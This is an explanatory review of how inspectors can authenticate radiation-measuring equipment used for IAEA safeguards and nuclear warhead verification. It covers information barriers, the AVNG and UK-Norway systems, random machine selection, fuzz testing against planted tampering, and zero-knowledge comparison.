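An operator who shares an instrument with the IAEA has opportunities to tamper with it, but an attacker could also compromise it long before it reaches the plant. IAEA equipment contains commercial parts, and outside companies make some of its components. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, Haddal, DeLand and colleagues examine each stage of an instrument's life, from first specification to disposal, for points where an attacker could get in. They list general risks, not faults found in particular IAEA instruments, and acknowledge knowing little about how the agency's equipment is made and shipped.

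They point out that ordinary equipment is fairly safe once it is in use, because its owner controls access to it, but IAEA safeguards equipment is used in someone else's plant. It is also easier to target when it is bought, because few customers need such equipment and an attacker can guess who is ordering it. The anonymous purchases that Tolk recommends for warhead equipment would help with a standard memory chip, but much less with a specialised detector.

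Commercial parts often have functions that the IAEA does not need. A manufacturer may turn off a Bluetooth radio in software, but someone else could turn it on again without the agency noticing. Haddal and colleagues prefer to disable such features in the hardware. They also warn that a radio signal or arrival at a particular location could trigger a hidden switch. The IAEA normally runs unattended systems for about 90 days at its headquarters before installing them, which is a good way to find parts that fail early but not to find hidden switches.

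Haddal and colleagues recommend protecting software on its way from the vendor by calculating a cryptographic fingerprint of what arrives and comparing it with one the vendor has sent by another route. This would reveal changes made in transit, but not changes made by the vendor, or by an intruder at the vendor before the vendor calculated the fingerprint.

The vulnerability review is the main defence against a dishonest or careless developer. Most of this equipment comes through national support programmes, in which member states develop technology for the IAEA. Haddal and colleagues report that the reviewers are independent and work through a different state's programme from the one that developed the instrument. They recommend another review after any modification, because each review covers only the version examined. Authorisation can take several years, so security features that were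 adequate in the design may be out of date by the time inspectors use the instrument.

### Current IAEA policy

The IAEA's policy on joint use, Policy Paper 20, came into force on 26 April 2006. Under the rules Tolk and Zendel describe, the Deputy Director General for Safeguards must approve every arrangement. If an instrument falls short of a requirement, the parties must agree on compensating measures. Even when the IAEA does not trust an operator's instrument, it can still check the instrument's data for consistency with other evidence.

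The agency is applying its joint-use requirements at J-MOX, a plant next to Rokkasho that is meant to make reactor fuel from Rokkasho's plutonium. *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues), a joint paper by the IAEA, the Japanese safeguards authority and JNFL, describes plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. Each of the three organisations will own and maintain part of the equipment. Construction began in 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and restarted in September 2022. JNFL then aimed to finish in the second half of 2024, but according to the paper, a delay was possible.

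To avoid expensive late changes like Rokkasho's, the parties have had a joint technical committee review the requirements, designs, test results and maintenance plans for shared equipment since 2006. Nothing moves to the next stage without the committee's approval. Because of the long interruption, some equipment may age in storage and its software may be out of date before the plant opens.

When Chew and colleagues wrote, the IAEA still had to work out how to securely split the signals and authenticate the data from a system that belonged to the plant's operator, JNFL. JNFL had hired Los Alamos to develop the system, which measures the plutonium left inside the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. The IAEA had also asked Los Alamos for help with the signal splitting and authentication. That made technical sense, since nobody knew the detectors better, but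 the IAEA would need someone else to do the vulnerability review if it wanted reviewers with no part in the design.

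## Warhead measurements behind an information barrier

An inspector who doubts a gauge at Rokkasho can study its raw readings or send a sample to the IAEA's laboratory. Neither is possible with a plutonium component from a warhead, because its shape and mass are secret and the raw readings would reveal much of this. The IAEA notes that Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires a state with nuclear weapons to make sure that even the agency learns nothing about how to design or make them.

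Measuring a warhead component makes the instrument sensitive too, since some part of it may still hold the readings. In *Defining the Questions*, Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues (2010) assume that the host will supply and handle the equipment, and that no part that has recorded classified information will leave the host's country or go to the monitor for analysis. The monitor may therefore never get to take apart the instrument that reported a pass. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the Soviet side could buy one American neutron detector in three and cut it open, and the Americans could take home a detector that had failed.

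### From a radiation spectrum to a light

An attribute measurement system is a set of detectors and computers that tests whether an object has agreed properties and shows the results as lights. The usual tests for plutonium are whether it is present, whether it is weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeds a threshold. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues (2010) describe one such system, the AVNG, in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*. A Russian weapons laboratory built it in a joint project with the United States.

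Gamma rays are enough for the first two tests. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A crystal of very pure germanium measures the energy of each ray that hits it, and a computer sorts the measurements into a spectrum. Peaks at plutonium's energies show that plutonium is present. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239 with little plutonium-240, so the computer compares the radiation from the two isotopes in a narrow band near 640 kiloelectronvolts. The light is green if there is less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239.

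Mass requires neutrons, because the metal absorbs most of the gamma rays from its own interior. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and emit several neutrons at once. The AVNG surrounds the container with 164 tubes of helium-3, a gas that captures neutrons, and its electronics count single neutrons as well as pairs and triplets that arrive almost together. Nicholas, MacArthur and Budlong-Sylvester, in *Arms Control, Disarmament Verification and Authentication*, give the equations. The one for single neutrons is:

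*S* = *F* × *ε* × *M* × *ν* × (1 + *α*)

*S* is the rate of single neutrons, and *F* is the number of spontaneous fissions per second. *ε* is the share of neutrons that the tubes detect, and *ν* is the average number of neutrons from a spontaneous fission. *M* accounts for neutrons that split more nuclei on their way out, and *α* for neutrons from other reactions. Calibration gives *ε*, and *ν* is a known constant, so the unknowns are *F*, *M* and *α*. The equations for pairs and triplets contain the same three unknowns, so the computer can solve for all of them.

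Suppose it finds 71,000 fissions per second. A gram of plutonium-240 undergoes about 470 per second, so the container holds about 150 grams of it. If the gamma rays gave a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06, there are 150 ÷ 0.06 = 2,500 grams of plutonium-239. The total is about 2.65 kilograms, ignoring the minor isotopes. If the agreed threshold is two kilograms, the light turns green, and the measurements and calculations stay secret.

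*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, a 2002 paper on the AVNG concept, explains how to keep the warhead measurements secret. The detectors and the computer that compares results with thresholds sit inside a shielded enclosure. The display, controls and power supply sit outside because the operator needs access to them. Anything that crosses between the two passes through a data barrier that lets only unclassified information through.

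The parties also need to fix the thresholds in advance. If the monitor could choose a new threshold for each run, ten runs would be enough to determine a mass between zero and eight kilograms to within about eight grams. Nicholas and colleagues add that even the reason for choosing an attribute has to be unclassified.

Attribute checks are imprecise because any lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the threshold passes, whether or not it came from a warhead. The alternative is to compare each item with a template, which is a stored measurement of a genuine one. Nicholas and colleagues point out that the template itself is probably classified, and that a host would need to fool the system only once, when the parties record the template.

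### Who holds the machine last

The conflict between certification and authentication is easiest to see by following one machine through an inspection.

1. The monitor delivers a clean machine. The host can't allow it near a warhead component without examining it in private, since it might contain a transmitter or a hidden memory chip. During this examination, the host could replace a chip with a rigged one.
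2. The monitor therefore wants another look. If it gets one in private, it could add the transmitter that the host has just ruled out, and the host would have to start again.
3. The host keeps the machine and makes the measurement, and the light turns green. The monitor would now like to take the machine home and dissect it, but the machine may hold the secret spectrum, so the host refuses.
4. The host could offer to erase or destroy the memory first. But a rigged program may have been in the same memory, and the host would be doing the erasing.

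A joint examination avoids the private access in the first two steps, but neither side can use very destructive tests or methods it wants to keep secret from the other. Kouzes and Fuller accept that the monitor never has last private access before a classified measurement. The host keeps this advantage even if the two sides design the machine together. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010), the host still supplies the equipment because its buildings have safety and security rules unrelated to the treaty.

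The monitor therefore needs some other source of confidence. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) states that if the monitor can't establish that the equipment is credible, it would be cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the container than the host's declaration about the equipment.

### The working groups and the first prototypes

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to examine the technical, legal and financial issues of having the IAEA verify plutonium and other fissile material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Some of this material was still in classified shapes, so the parties needed an information barrier.

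American experts were working on the same problem for other possible agreements. *The Functional Requirements and Design Basis for Information Barriers* (Fuller, 2012) summarises a workshop at Sandia on 2–4 February 1999, where the Information Barrier Working Group set out what a barrier had to do and what its main parts were. A second group, the Authentication Task Force, followed in September 2000. The Energy and Defense departments jointly funded both groups.

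The first Trilateral prototype came between the two. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, reports that American experts built it and showed it to Russian and IAEA specialists at Los Alamos in June 1999. It tested for the presence of plutonium, the isotopic ratio and the mass. The builders used several technical solutions to stimulate discussion. The neutron part ran the IAEA's standard software on a desktop computer with Windows, while the gamma part used a small computer with MS-DOS, an older and much simpler operating system. The prototype measured only small plutonium sources. The United States had not certified it for secret items and nobody had authenticated it, so the trial showed that the measurement was possible but did not address either side's worries.

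### The demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000

The next system was meant to deal with those worries. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for it, and three American laboratories built it. From 14 to 17 August 2000, they demonstrated it to a Russian delegation, using unclassified plutonium samples and a component from an American nuclear weapon. It tested six attributes in about an hour.

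| Attribute | Condition for a green light | What a red light could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Plutonium is in the container | An empty container or another material |
| Isotopic ratio | Less than 0.1 of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel |
| Mass | More than 500 grams | A token amount |
| Age | Long enough since chemical separation | Newly produced plutonium |
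| Chemical form | Not plutonium oxide | Powder in place of a metal component |
| Symmetry | Within 15 percent of symmetrical about an axis | Loose scraps |

The thresholds were lenient. A container meant to hold a four-kilogram component would still have passed the mass test after someone had removed three kilograms. A higher mass threshold would catch more cheating, but the monitor would also learn more about the component.

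Most of the engineering protected the host. Each computer handled only its own measurements and ran a program small enough for a floppy disk, stored on a read-only chip. A mechanical iris in front of each gamma detector kept the count rate the same for every source, so the counting time would reveal nothing. If someone opened the enclosure, or put a secret item in while the system was in its open mode, a "security watchdog" cut the power and the computers lost the contents of their working memory. That would also have deprived a monitor of the data when investigating a suspicious run.

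White calls the demonstration very successful. He gives good evidence that it met its first stated aim, which was to show the Russians that a system could examine a classified component without revealing secrets. Nicholas and colleagues later described it as the only measurement of its kind. The second aim was to convince the Russians that an inspecting party could fully authenticate such a system. The Americans wrote extensive documentation as if Russia would authenticate this one, but White does not report that Russia did so. The machine was also entirely American, so a Russian specialist watching its lights had little more reason to trust them than a visitor would have with any other country's machine.

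### Rules for equipment that a monitor can inspect

The Authentication Task Force met a month after the demonstration. Kouzes and colleagues report that it had working groups on procedures, hardware, software and policy. One likely use was a Russian storage site at Mayak, built with American money to hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. Russia was to build the site's monitoring equipment. One instrument would check the isotopes in every arriving canister, and an attribute measurement system would test a sample of the stored canisters more thoroughly.

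The design rules for that equipment make sense if one imagines an inspector with limited time looking for a hidden switch. The inspector has to be able to trace every connection, so Geelhood and colleagues rule out hand-wired circuit boards. The software should not change itself while it runs, and should preferably run directly from a read-only chip, so that the inspector can compare its contents with an approved copy. The builder must disable unused hardware. The shielding has to block signals in both directions, because a radio signal from outside could trigger a switch.

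Kouzes and Fuller want the monitor to have the software's source code. The monitor should then build the executable program from it, using the same compiler and settings as the host, and check that the result is identical to the program in the machine. Without this comparison, even a careful reading of the source code gives no assurance about what is running. They also propose five levels of authentication, from 0 for equipment that nobody has authenticated to 4 for the most authentication that is economically possible, and prefer level 3 for monitoring equipment.

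The rules call for little or no operating system, and Geelhood and colleagues consider operating systems generally impossible to authenticate. American designers did not always follow this rule. From 2005 to 2008, Los Alamos built a system that used ordinary commercial products wherever possible. It ran Windows XP Embedded from a 400-megabyte disc, and a script simulated keyboard and mouse input.

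White concludes that commercial equipment made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate. The argument for buying it was that a company with thousands of customers has no reason to rig one customer's unit, outsiders have already tested its products widely, and anonymous purchases make tampering even harder. But commercial products have many functions that the measurement does not need, and companies rarely release their designs.

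By contrast, the designers simplified another part of the same system, replacing the general-purpose computer that had combined the results in earlier systems with a single 8-bit microcontroller, a far simpler chip. They also eliminated the battery-powered clock by mounting two weak radioactive sources on the gamma detector. One decayed quickly and the other slowly, so the ratio of their activities showed how much time had passed. They presumably wanted to avoid a battery because it can also preserve data in memory after someone cuts the power.

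Reliability matters for authentication too, because a monitor has to authenticate the machine again after each repair. The designers estimated an 82.5 percent chance that the system would run for ten years without needing a replacement part.

### The Russian-built AVNG

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, after the political climate changed in Washington and Moscow. By then, the parties had a model agreement and a provisional specification for a shared measurement system. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, by the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, describes the measurement method as one of the Initiative's most important results. The United States and Russia continued developing the hardware under another agreement. According to Smith and MacArthur's *AVNG* (2019), all three parties to the Initiative took part in the initial design, the United States paid, and VNIIEF,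 the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built and demonstrated the system.

VNIIEF built a shielded room instead of using shielded boxes as the Americans had, and it relied more on software to protect the data. Its first control system had more than a hundred signal lines and proved unreliable. The engineers then switched to ready-made modules, each with one defined function. Inspectors could more easily see what each module was for, but would still have to check that it had no other function.

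According to *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), the system's main safeguard for the monitoring party was that it had two modes. In the classified mode, people outside saw only three pairs of red and green lights. In the unclassified mode, a screen also showed the gamma spectrum, the neutron results and the calculated values. The Americans could check the whole calculation on a known item and then see the same machine show a green light for a secret one.

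This works only if the machine measures both items in the same way. The designers used two computers to ensure that it did. A control computer identified the kind of container inside, using optical sensors to check for two grooves that only the containers for unclassified items had. A separate computer took the measurements. It could send data to the control computer but not receive any from it, so it got no direct signal of whether anyone would see its working.

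The link closed one path for a hidden switch but left others open. The measurement computer still received radiation measurements from each item, and a rigged program might have recognised the test items by their spectrum. The host could have made this easy by adding a trace of another radioactive material to the test items. Finding such a program would have required searching the software and the chips.

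VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to American observers over three days in June 2009. The observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, with a telephone line to the operators, and watched each morning's video in the afternoon with Russian experts. They had several ways to check that the video was genuine:

- They telephoned requests at particular times, such as asking the operators to smile and wave, and looked for the result in the recording.
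- Each morning, they handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear in that day's video.
- They chose which test item the operators would measure next, and once had them run a calibration with an empty container in place of the one that held the calibration sources.

These checks gave good evidence that the recording was fresh and that the operators had done what the observers asked, but much less evidence about the inside of the computers.

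The test items were plutonium reference materials that the Mayak plant had made for this purpose. Another Russian institute measured them and sent the data to the United States, where analysts confirmed that the data matched the certificates. The items then went to Sarov in sealed containers, and the two sides checked the seals there. American confidence in the test items therefore depended on Russian measurements. It would have been stronger if Americans had measured the plutonium with their own instruments, though that may be hard to arrange for kilogram quantities in a Russian weapons laboratory.

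One advantage of joint design was that the Americans recognised every component when they saw the system, because they had discussed it for years. Early in the project, the two teams met twice a year, held monthly telephone conferences and exchanged emails freely. Luke concludes that adversaries can design a measurement system together with a great deal of work, but thinks the AVNG took much too long. Budgets and policy caused some of the delay, as did heavy staff turnover. He also doubts that general research on better barriers is worth the money, because each barrier has to fit the measurements of a particular agreement.

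### Britain and Norway

In the American and Russian projects, both countries already had nuclear weapons and knew roughly what the other was hiding. Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could also take part. Four Norwegian laboratories worked with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and neither side could use any information that might help someone build a weapon.

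Norway and the United Kingdom developed their information barrier jointly. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a light, battery-powered unit made from standard commercial components and connected to a gamma detector. It tests only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. Leaving out a mass test removed the need for a large neutron counter and made the system easier to examine, but the result provides less information about what is in the container.

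The early versions had used substitutes for plutonium. In autumn 2012, the team tested the unit on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. The samples had a range of isotopic ratios and weighed hundreds of grams each. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested it on internationally recognised plutonium standards in 2014.

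These tests let the team estimate how often the unit gives a wrong answer in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom see interpreting results from unknown items in the field as the remaining challenge. If a genuine item passed 95 percent of the time, an honest host that presented 20 genuine items would have a 64 percent chance of at least one red light, so the treaty would need a rule for handling red lights. If the rule allowed many repeat measurements, a cheating host could also keep retesting a fake item in the hope that it would pass.

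The two countries also practised inspections. In 2008 and 2009, Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the imaginary "Odin class" weapon (UK government, 2012). The countries swapped roles in December 2010, when Norwegian inspectors visited an Atomic Weapons Establishment site in Britain to prepare for later measurements.

The inspectors left the visit without a workable inspection plan. Their British hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The hosts would not discuss how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or the radiation detector would work on it. The inspectors knew too little about the building to rule out "spoofing" of the measurement, such as by interfering with the detector's surroundings. Fire and explosives rules also cut into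 their time.

None of these difficulties involved the information barrier's electronics. Even a detector that worked exactly as claimed would have been of limited use to inspectors who did not know what was around it.

### Choosing at random and testing with known sources

The most developed way around the problem of last access is random selection, in which the monitor picks one machine to use and at least one to take home from several that the host has certified. MacArthur and colleagues make it part of a longer procedure for authenticating and certifying a system at the same time. The two sides first design the system together, and each receives a reference copy. After the monitor makes its selection, the two sides seal the remaining machines as spares, the monitor dissects the machine it took home, and both sides test the chosen machine together at the host's site before the measurement.

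The host is the last to inspect in private the machine that measures the secret item, while the monitor has unlimited private access to another machine that has never been near such an item. Kouzes and Fuller think that selecting machines at random may be the most powerful authentication tool, because anyone who rigs a machine knows that the monitor may pick it to take apart.

Machine selection depends on custody. The host has to know that nobody has touched the chosen machine since certification. The monitor, working inside the host's building, has to know that nobody has exchanged either machine after the choice. Hauck and colleagues add that inspectors can be misled by the techniques of stage magicians, a problem engineers had mostly ignored. An observer distracted by a fire alarm or a medical emergency can miss the exchange of an object in plain view. Hosts can also steer a choice by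 making some machines easier to reach or by creating time pressure, and people who have been steered often invent reasons for their choice afterwards.

If inspectors randomly choose one of ten machines to take home, the host's best chance of cheating undetected is about 28 percent. If the host could steer the inspectors towards a particular machine, it could leave that one clean and rig the other nine, and the cheating would always succeed. Hauck and colleagues recommend sealing each machine as soon as the inspectors have chosen it and limiting conversation with the host. Rolling dice to make the choice would be a simple defence against steering, but it would not prevent the host from swapping machines.

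The joint test at the host's site is also hard. Ideally, a monitor would test the equipment with a plutonium item whose contents it trusts, without the host knowing which item it was. But the item would have to contain kilograms of plutonium, which only the host can supply and handle on its site, and MacArthur and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how to hide the item's identity from the host. They suggest an electronic generator that imitates the detectors' signals, which would test everything except the detectors.

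Hauck and colleagues call complete functional testing the strongest form of authentication if it is feasible. That holds only if the tests include every possible trigger for a hidden switch, and no test programme could cover them all. In practice, tests with known radioactive sources are good for finding faults and crude tampering, but inspectors have to dissect a copy of the equipment to find subtler tampering.

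The 2012 procedure was a proposal, and its designers listed its gaps. Nobody had thoroughly studied which tests a host would allow on its own site, and the practical details of random selection were "not well understood". The AVNG's modules might have suited random selection, but the 2009 demonstration used it only for choosing test items. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) described assuring both sides at once as a continuing challenge, made harder by programmable chips. They proposed dividing the equipment into modules, so that one side could supply a part that mattered to it and that the other side could also trust. They thought this might be a major breakthrough.

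### The charge of security theatre

Roger Johnston and Jon Warner, who tested security devices at Argonne National Laboratory, doubt that these methods can work. Their paper *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* uses "security theater" to mean measures that look like security but would hardly slow down a determined adversary. They say an information barrier must work reliably, must not leak, and must let inspectors believe its results even when the inspected country builds and runs it. They consider the first two requirements solvable but suspect that the third may not be.

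They support this with a list of 25 warning signs, including political pressure to deploy something quickly, developers who badly want their device to work, and a lack of hostile testing until the design is nearly finished. By their count, work on information barriers shows 17 of the signs, or 68 percent, and may show five more. Seals score 64 percent. The two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present for sensitive work, scores 24 percent. They also argue that researchers have concentrated on software integrity, encryption and the hidden switch, which they do not consider the most likely lines of attack.

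The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the signs, such as a very difficult security problem or substantial past spending, would apply to any serious attempt to verify warheads. Johnston and Warner say the best way to identify security theatre is a full attempt to defeat the device, but they base their verdict on the checklist, their general experience and their doubts about the third requirement. They do not report breaking into any particular information barrier.

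The Los Alamos papers supply part of a reply. Thron and colleagues describe authentication as many measures that each add some confidence, such as joint design, seals, the two modes and the random choice of test items. They do not claim that it gives absolute confidence. The number of measures would not reassure Johnston and Warner, who list reliance on multiple layers as a warning sign.

Adding layers can lower or raise a monitor's confidence, depending on whether every layer must succeed or any one is enough. Hauck and colleagues say that a monitor's overall confidence is the product of its confidence in each element. If a result depends on four steps and the monitor is 90 percent sure of each, it can be only about 66 percent sure of the result. This calculation is right for a sequence such as choosing a machine, guarding it, taking it home and dissecting it, because one failure ruins the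 rest. Independent checks against the same attack raise confidence, because an intruder has to get past all of them. If a seal and a camera would each miss one attempt in five, both would miss only one in 25, provided that the same trick did not defeat both.

The critics have a stronger case on timing. The US group working on authentication started only after the Los Alamos demonstration, when the machine was already complete. This was partly corrected only in the third generation of American systems, which followed the one built from commercial products. Nicholas and colleagues describe a design meant for random selection, which teams from several laboratories would attack.

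Johnston and Warner also concede that theatre can be useful. It can give inspectors a reason to be inside a nuclear facility, where what they notice and hear may be worth more than the instrument's result. The American observers at Sarov got less of this than they might have, because they watched the AVNG on video from a conference room. They probably learned more of this kind from their years of technical meetings with the people who built it. A monitor that received a finished machine from the host would have had neither source of knowledge.

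## Experiments in checking electronics that the other side could have altered

A monitor usually cannot take apart a machine that has measured a warhead, because the machine may still hold secrets. Several research groups have therefore tried to make electronics easier to check, or to avoid using electronics where secrets are involved. Their experiments were small, and none involved a real warhead.

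### A radiation detector built on a 1970s processor

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. It runs at 1 megahertz, compared with 16 megahertz for the processor in the British and Norwegian barrier and 866 for the one in the team's previous prototype.

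They give two reasons for trusting such an old chip. Its limited computing power leaves almost no room for a hidden program to run. Its designers could hardly have planted a switch to defeat a treaty instrument that nobody had thought of yet.

The 6502 is also useful because it is so common. Its current manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. A monitor could therefore buy its own examples almost anywhere and compare them with the enthusiasts' circuit diagram, which neither government produced.

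The detector itself is a crystal of sodium iodide that gives off a flash of light for each gamma ray. One custom card in the Apple supplies high voltage to the light sensor, and another turns each flash into a number from 0 to 255. The computer sorts 262,144 flashes by size, which takes two to three minutes, and merges the result into 12 broad bins. It then compares them with a template recorded from a reference item:

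*χ*² = sum over the 12 bins of (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*

*M* is the new item's count in a bin and *T* is the template's count for the same bin. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the new item gives 10,100, that bin adds 1 to the total. If the item gives 11,000, the bin adds 100, which was the limit on the total for a pass. Kütt and Glaser chose this limit arbitrarily and expect treaty parties to negotiate a real one.

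The reference item was a pair of weak cobalt-60 sources, and the fake was the same pair with a little caesium-137 added. The team measured each 150 times, and their scores were clearly separate. With no errors in 150 tries, the true error rate could still be as high as 2 percent. The fake was also fairly easy to recognise, because caesium adds a gamma-ray peak that cobalt lacks. A cheating host would try to match the genuine spectrum.

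The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly as many characters as two pages of print, so an inspector could read every instruction. Kütt and Glaser are considering storing it on punched cards, which would make it easier to see what the machine is running.

The argument from age applies to the processor but not to the two cards, which are new. The team published the cards' circuit diagrams, but one card contains a commercial high-voltage module. A monitor would also have to confirm that the chip in the socket is a 6502. A host could put a modern chip into an old-looking package, and the 6502's published circuit would help the host imitate the original's behaviour.

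Kütt and Glaser left this check to future work. They suggest comparing the chip with the known design under an X-ray microscope, or establishing the chip's age or origin. The X-ray check looks feasible because the 6502 uses 8-micrometre technology, and commercial X-ray scanners typically resolve details of 0.3 to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026).

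### Inspecting equipment while people are building it

A 1-megahertz processor will not suit every measurement. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, expects future treaties to need more complex equipment and sets out a framework, developed at Sandia, for checking it during development. The parties first agree on a complete list of what the equipment may do, and anything not on the list is forbidden. They then check the output of each stage against the output of the stage before. For a circuit board, the checks would run as follows:

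1. Engineers draw the circuit, and the parties compare the drawing with the agreed list.
2. Software converts the drawing into a netlist, which records every component and connection. The parties compare the netlist with the drawing.
3. Engineers arrange the components on a board, and the parties compare this layout with the netlist.
4. A factory makes the board, and the parties compare it with the layout.

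Some of these comparisons can be exact, as when the parties check the program in a machine against a copy they already trust. At other stages, no trusted copy exists yet, or more than one output can be correct, as when two compilers turn the same source code into different machine code. The parties then need a functional comparison, in which they check whether the output does everything the previous stage called for and nothing else. Brotz expects functional comparisons to leave some doubt even when the result is a match, and many of the tools for making them do not exist yet.

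Under the framework, testers count how many honest designs such a tool accepts and how many designs with added or missing functions it rejects. Brotz suggests that one organisation could develop equipment while another runs blind tests on it.

The paper contains no such results, and any would need careful interpretation. A tool that rejected all 20 altered circuits in a test could still miss about 14 percent of similar ones, and a hostile engineer might think of alterations that the testers had not.

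Brotz also requires the monitor to treat ordinary commercial equipment as host-supplied if the host buys it in a shop and has sole control of it before the inspection.

American laboratories took a related approach in *Authentication and Certification Approach* (Warner, Tanner and colleagues, 2017), which applied a checklist to a handheld radiation detector. Jon Warner had earlier criticised information barriers as security theatre. The team planned to test one unit in the laboratory without damaging it, then use the results to judge copies in the field. This works only if the copies match the tested unit, so the monitor still needs a way to detect changes made after the laboratory tests.

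### Random tests before and after the host has the machine

Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues developed a way to check a whole instrument for tampering at once (*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, 2024). Fuzz testing began as a way to find software bugs by feeding a program random inputs. In their method, the inputs are random settings of a radiation detector, and the results serve as a fingerprint of its hardware, firmware and software.

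The monitor first takes a series of measurements with the detector at random settings, which it keeps secret. The host then receives the detector for certification and could tamper with it. After the treaty measurement, the monitor takes the detector back and repeats the series with the same settings. If nobody has changed anything, the two series should agree apart from the random variation in radioactive decay.

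To compare two gamma-ray spectra, Vavrek and colleagues square the difference between the two counts in each of 1,024 channels and divide it by their sum. The average over all channels is about 1 if the spectra differ only by chance. An average above a set threshold triggers an alarm, even if it is the only high value in a series.

The team used a sodium iodide detector, a small Linux computer and a weak caesium-137 source. Each series had 100 measurements of 30 seconds. The team then tampered with numpy, a widely used software library, in two ways. They left the analysis program unchanged, so checking that program's code would not have revealed the tampering.

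The first attack duplicated 10 percent of the gamma rays at random between 2 and 3 p.m., when the treaty measurement was due. A warhead missing 10 percent of its gamma-emitting material would then have looked complete. The other attack added or removed counts to bring the total closer to the expected value.

| Planted tampering | Alarm threshold | Above threshold, untouched detector | Above threshold, altered detector |
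|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered by the clock | 2 | 0 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Triggered by the count | 4 | 1 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The monitor's random settings exposed the clock attack because they included the measurement time, which varied between 1 and 4 p.m. About a third of the measurements fell in the attack's window, and the extra counts showed up because no material was missing from the test source. Random changes to the detector's gain and pulse width exposed the other attack by altering the total count, which triggered the planted code's correction.

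Both altered detectors would have raised the alarm, but so would one of the two untouched ones. That detector's only high value came from the first measurement, and Vavrek and colleagues suspect it was still settling after start-up. They had also raised the threshold from 2 to 4 for that test, probably because the detector's response had drifted. Temperature affects this kind of detector, and the team repeated each series in the same place within a few hours. A treaty detector might travel abroad and come back weeks later, so false alarms could be much more common.

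The detection figures also depend on the width of the trigger's time window. If the host could predict the time of the treaty measurement closely enough to use a one-minute window, 100 random times spread over three hours would all miss it about 57 percent of the time. The monitor could improve its odds by choosing more times near the scheduled measurement.

More random settings would not help against a program that acted only when it detected the spectrum of plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, because the caesium source would never trigger it. Vavrek and colleagues suggest testing with plutonium or uranium sources, although these are harder to handle in the field.

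The method also assumes that the monitor gets the machine back before the host can undo its changes. Malicious code might delete itself after the treaty measurement, so it would be useful to run the series both before and after the measurement, if the treaty allowed it. This test works poorly on information barriers because they accept few inputs and typically report between one and six bits. If the host would not return a machine after a secret measurement, it could still let the monitor test unused copies, and running a different series on each copy would cover more settings.

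### Comparing warheads without trusted electronics

Past treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, partly because it is difficult to verify warheads without leaking their design, as *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* points out. A zero-knowledge comparison is meant to show the monitor that two objects match and reveal nothing else about them. If the measurement itself hides the design, no computer is needed to hide it.

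Marleau examines a design by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston. In it, a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead and into an array of bubble detectors, which form visible bubbles when neutrons hit them and need no electronics. The host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles to cancel out the image of a genuine warhead. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

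| Position behind the warhead | Preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick part | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 350 | 1,150 |
| Thin part | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Edge | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

The monitor sees only the totals. A genuine warhead produces a total of 1,000 everywhere, so the image is flat and shows nothing about the warhead's shape. The fake lets too many neutrons through its thick part and leaves a bright spot. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32, so a reading of 1,150 is unlikely to be chance. If the preloads vary randomly in the same way as the neutron counts, the noise in the totals does not reveal the shape either.

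A dishonest host could preload a set of detectors to cancel out a fake warhead instead of a genuine one. The monitor therefore decides which set of detectors goes with which object, and one of the objects is a standard warhead that the monitor already accepts as genuine. Suppose there are two sets and two objects, and the host has prepared one set for the fake. The host avoids detection only if the monitor pairs that set with the fake, which has a probability of one half. Over ten rounds, with fresh detectors each time, the probability of avoiding detection in every round falls below 0.1 percent.

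This removes the computer but not the need for authentication. The host owns the preloads, the measurement and the result, and Marleau asks how the inspector can know that a relevant measurement took place. For example, if the host preloaded every detector to 1,000 and left the neutron source off, the image would be perfectly flat and the warhead would pass.

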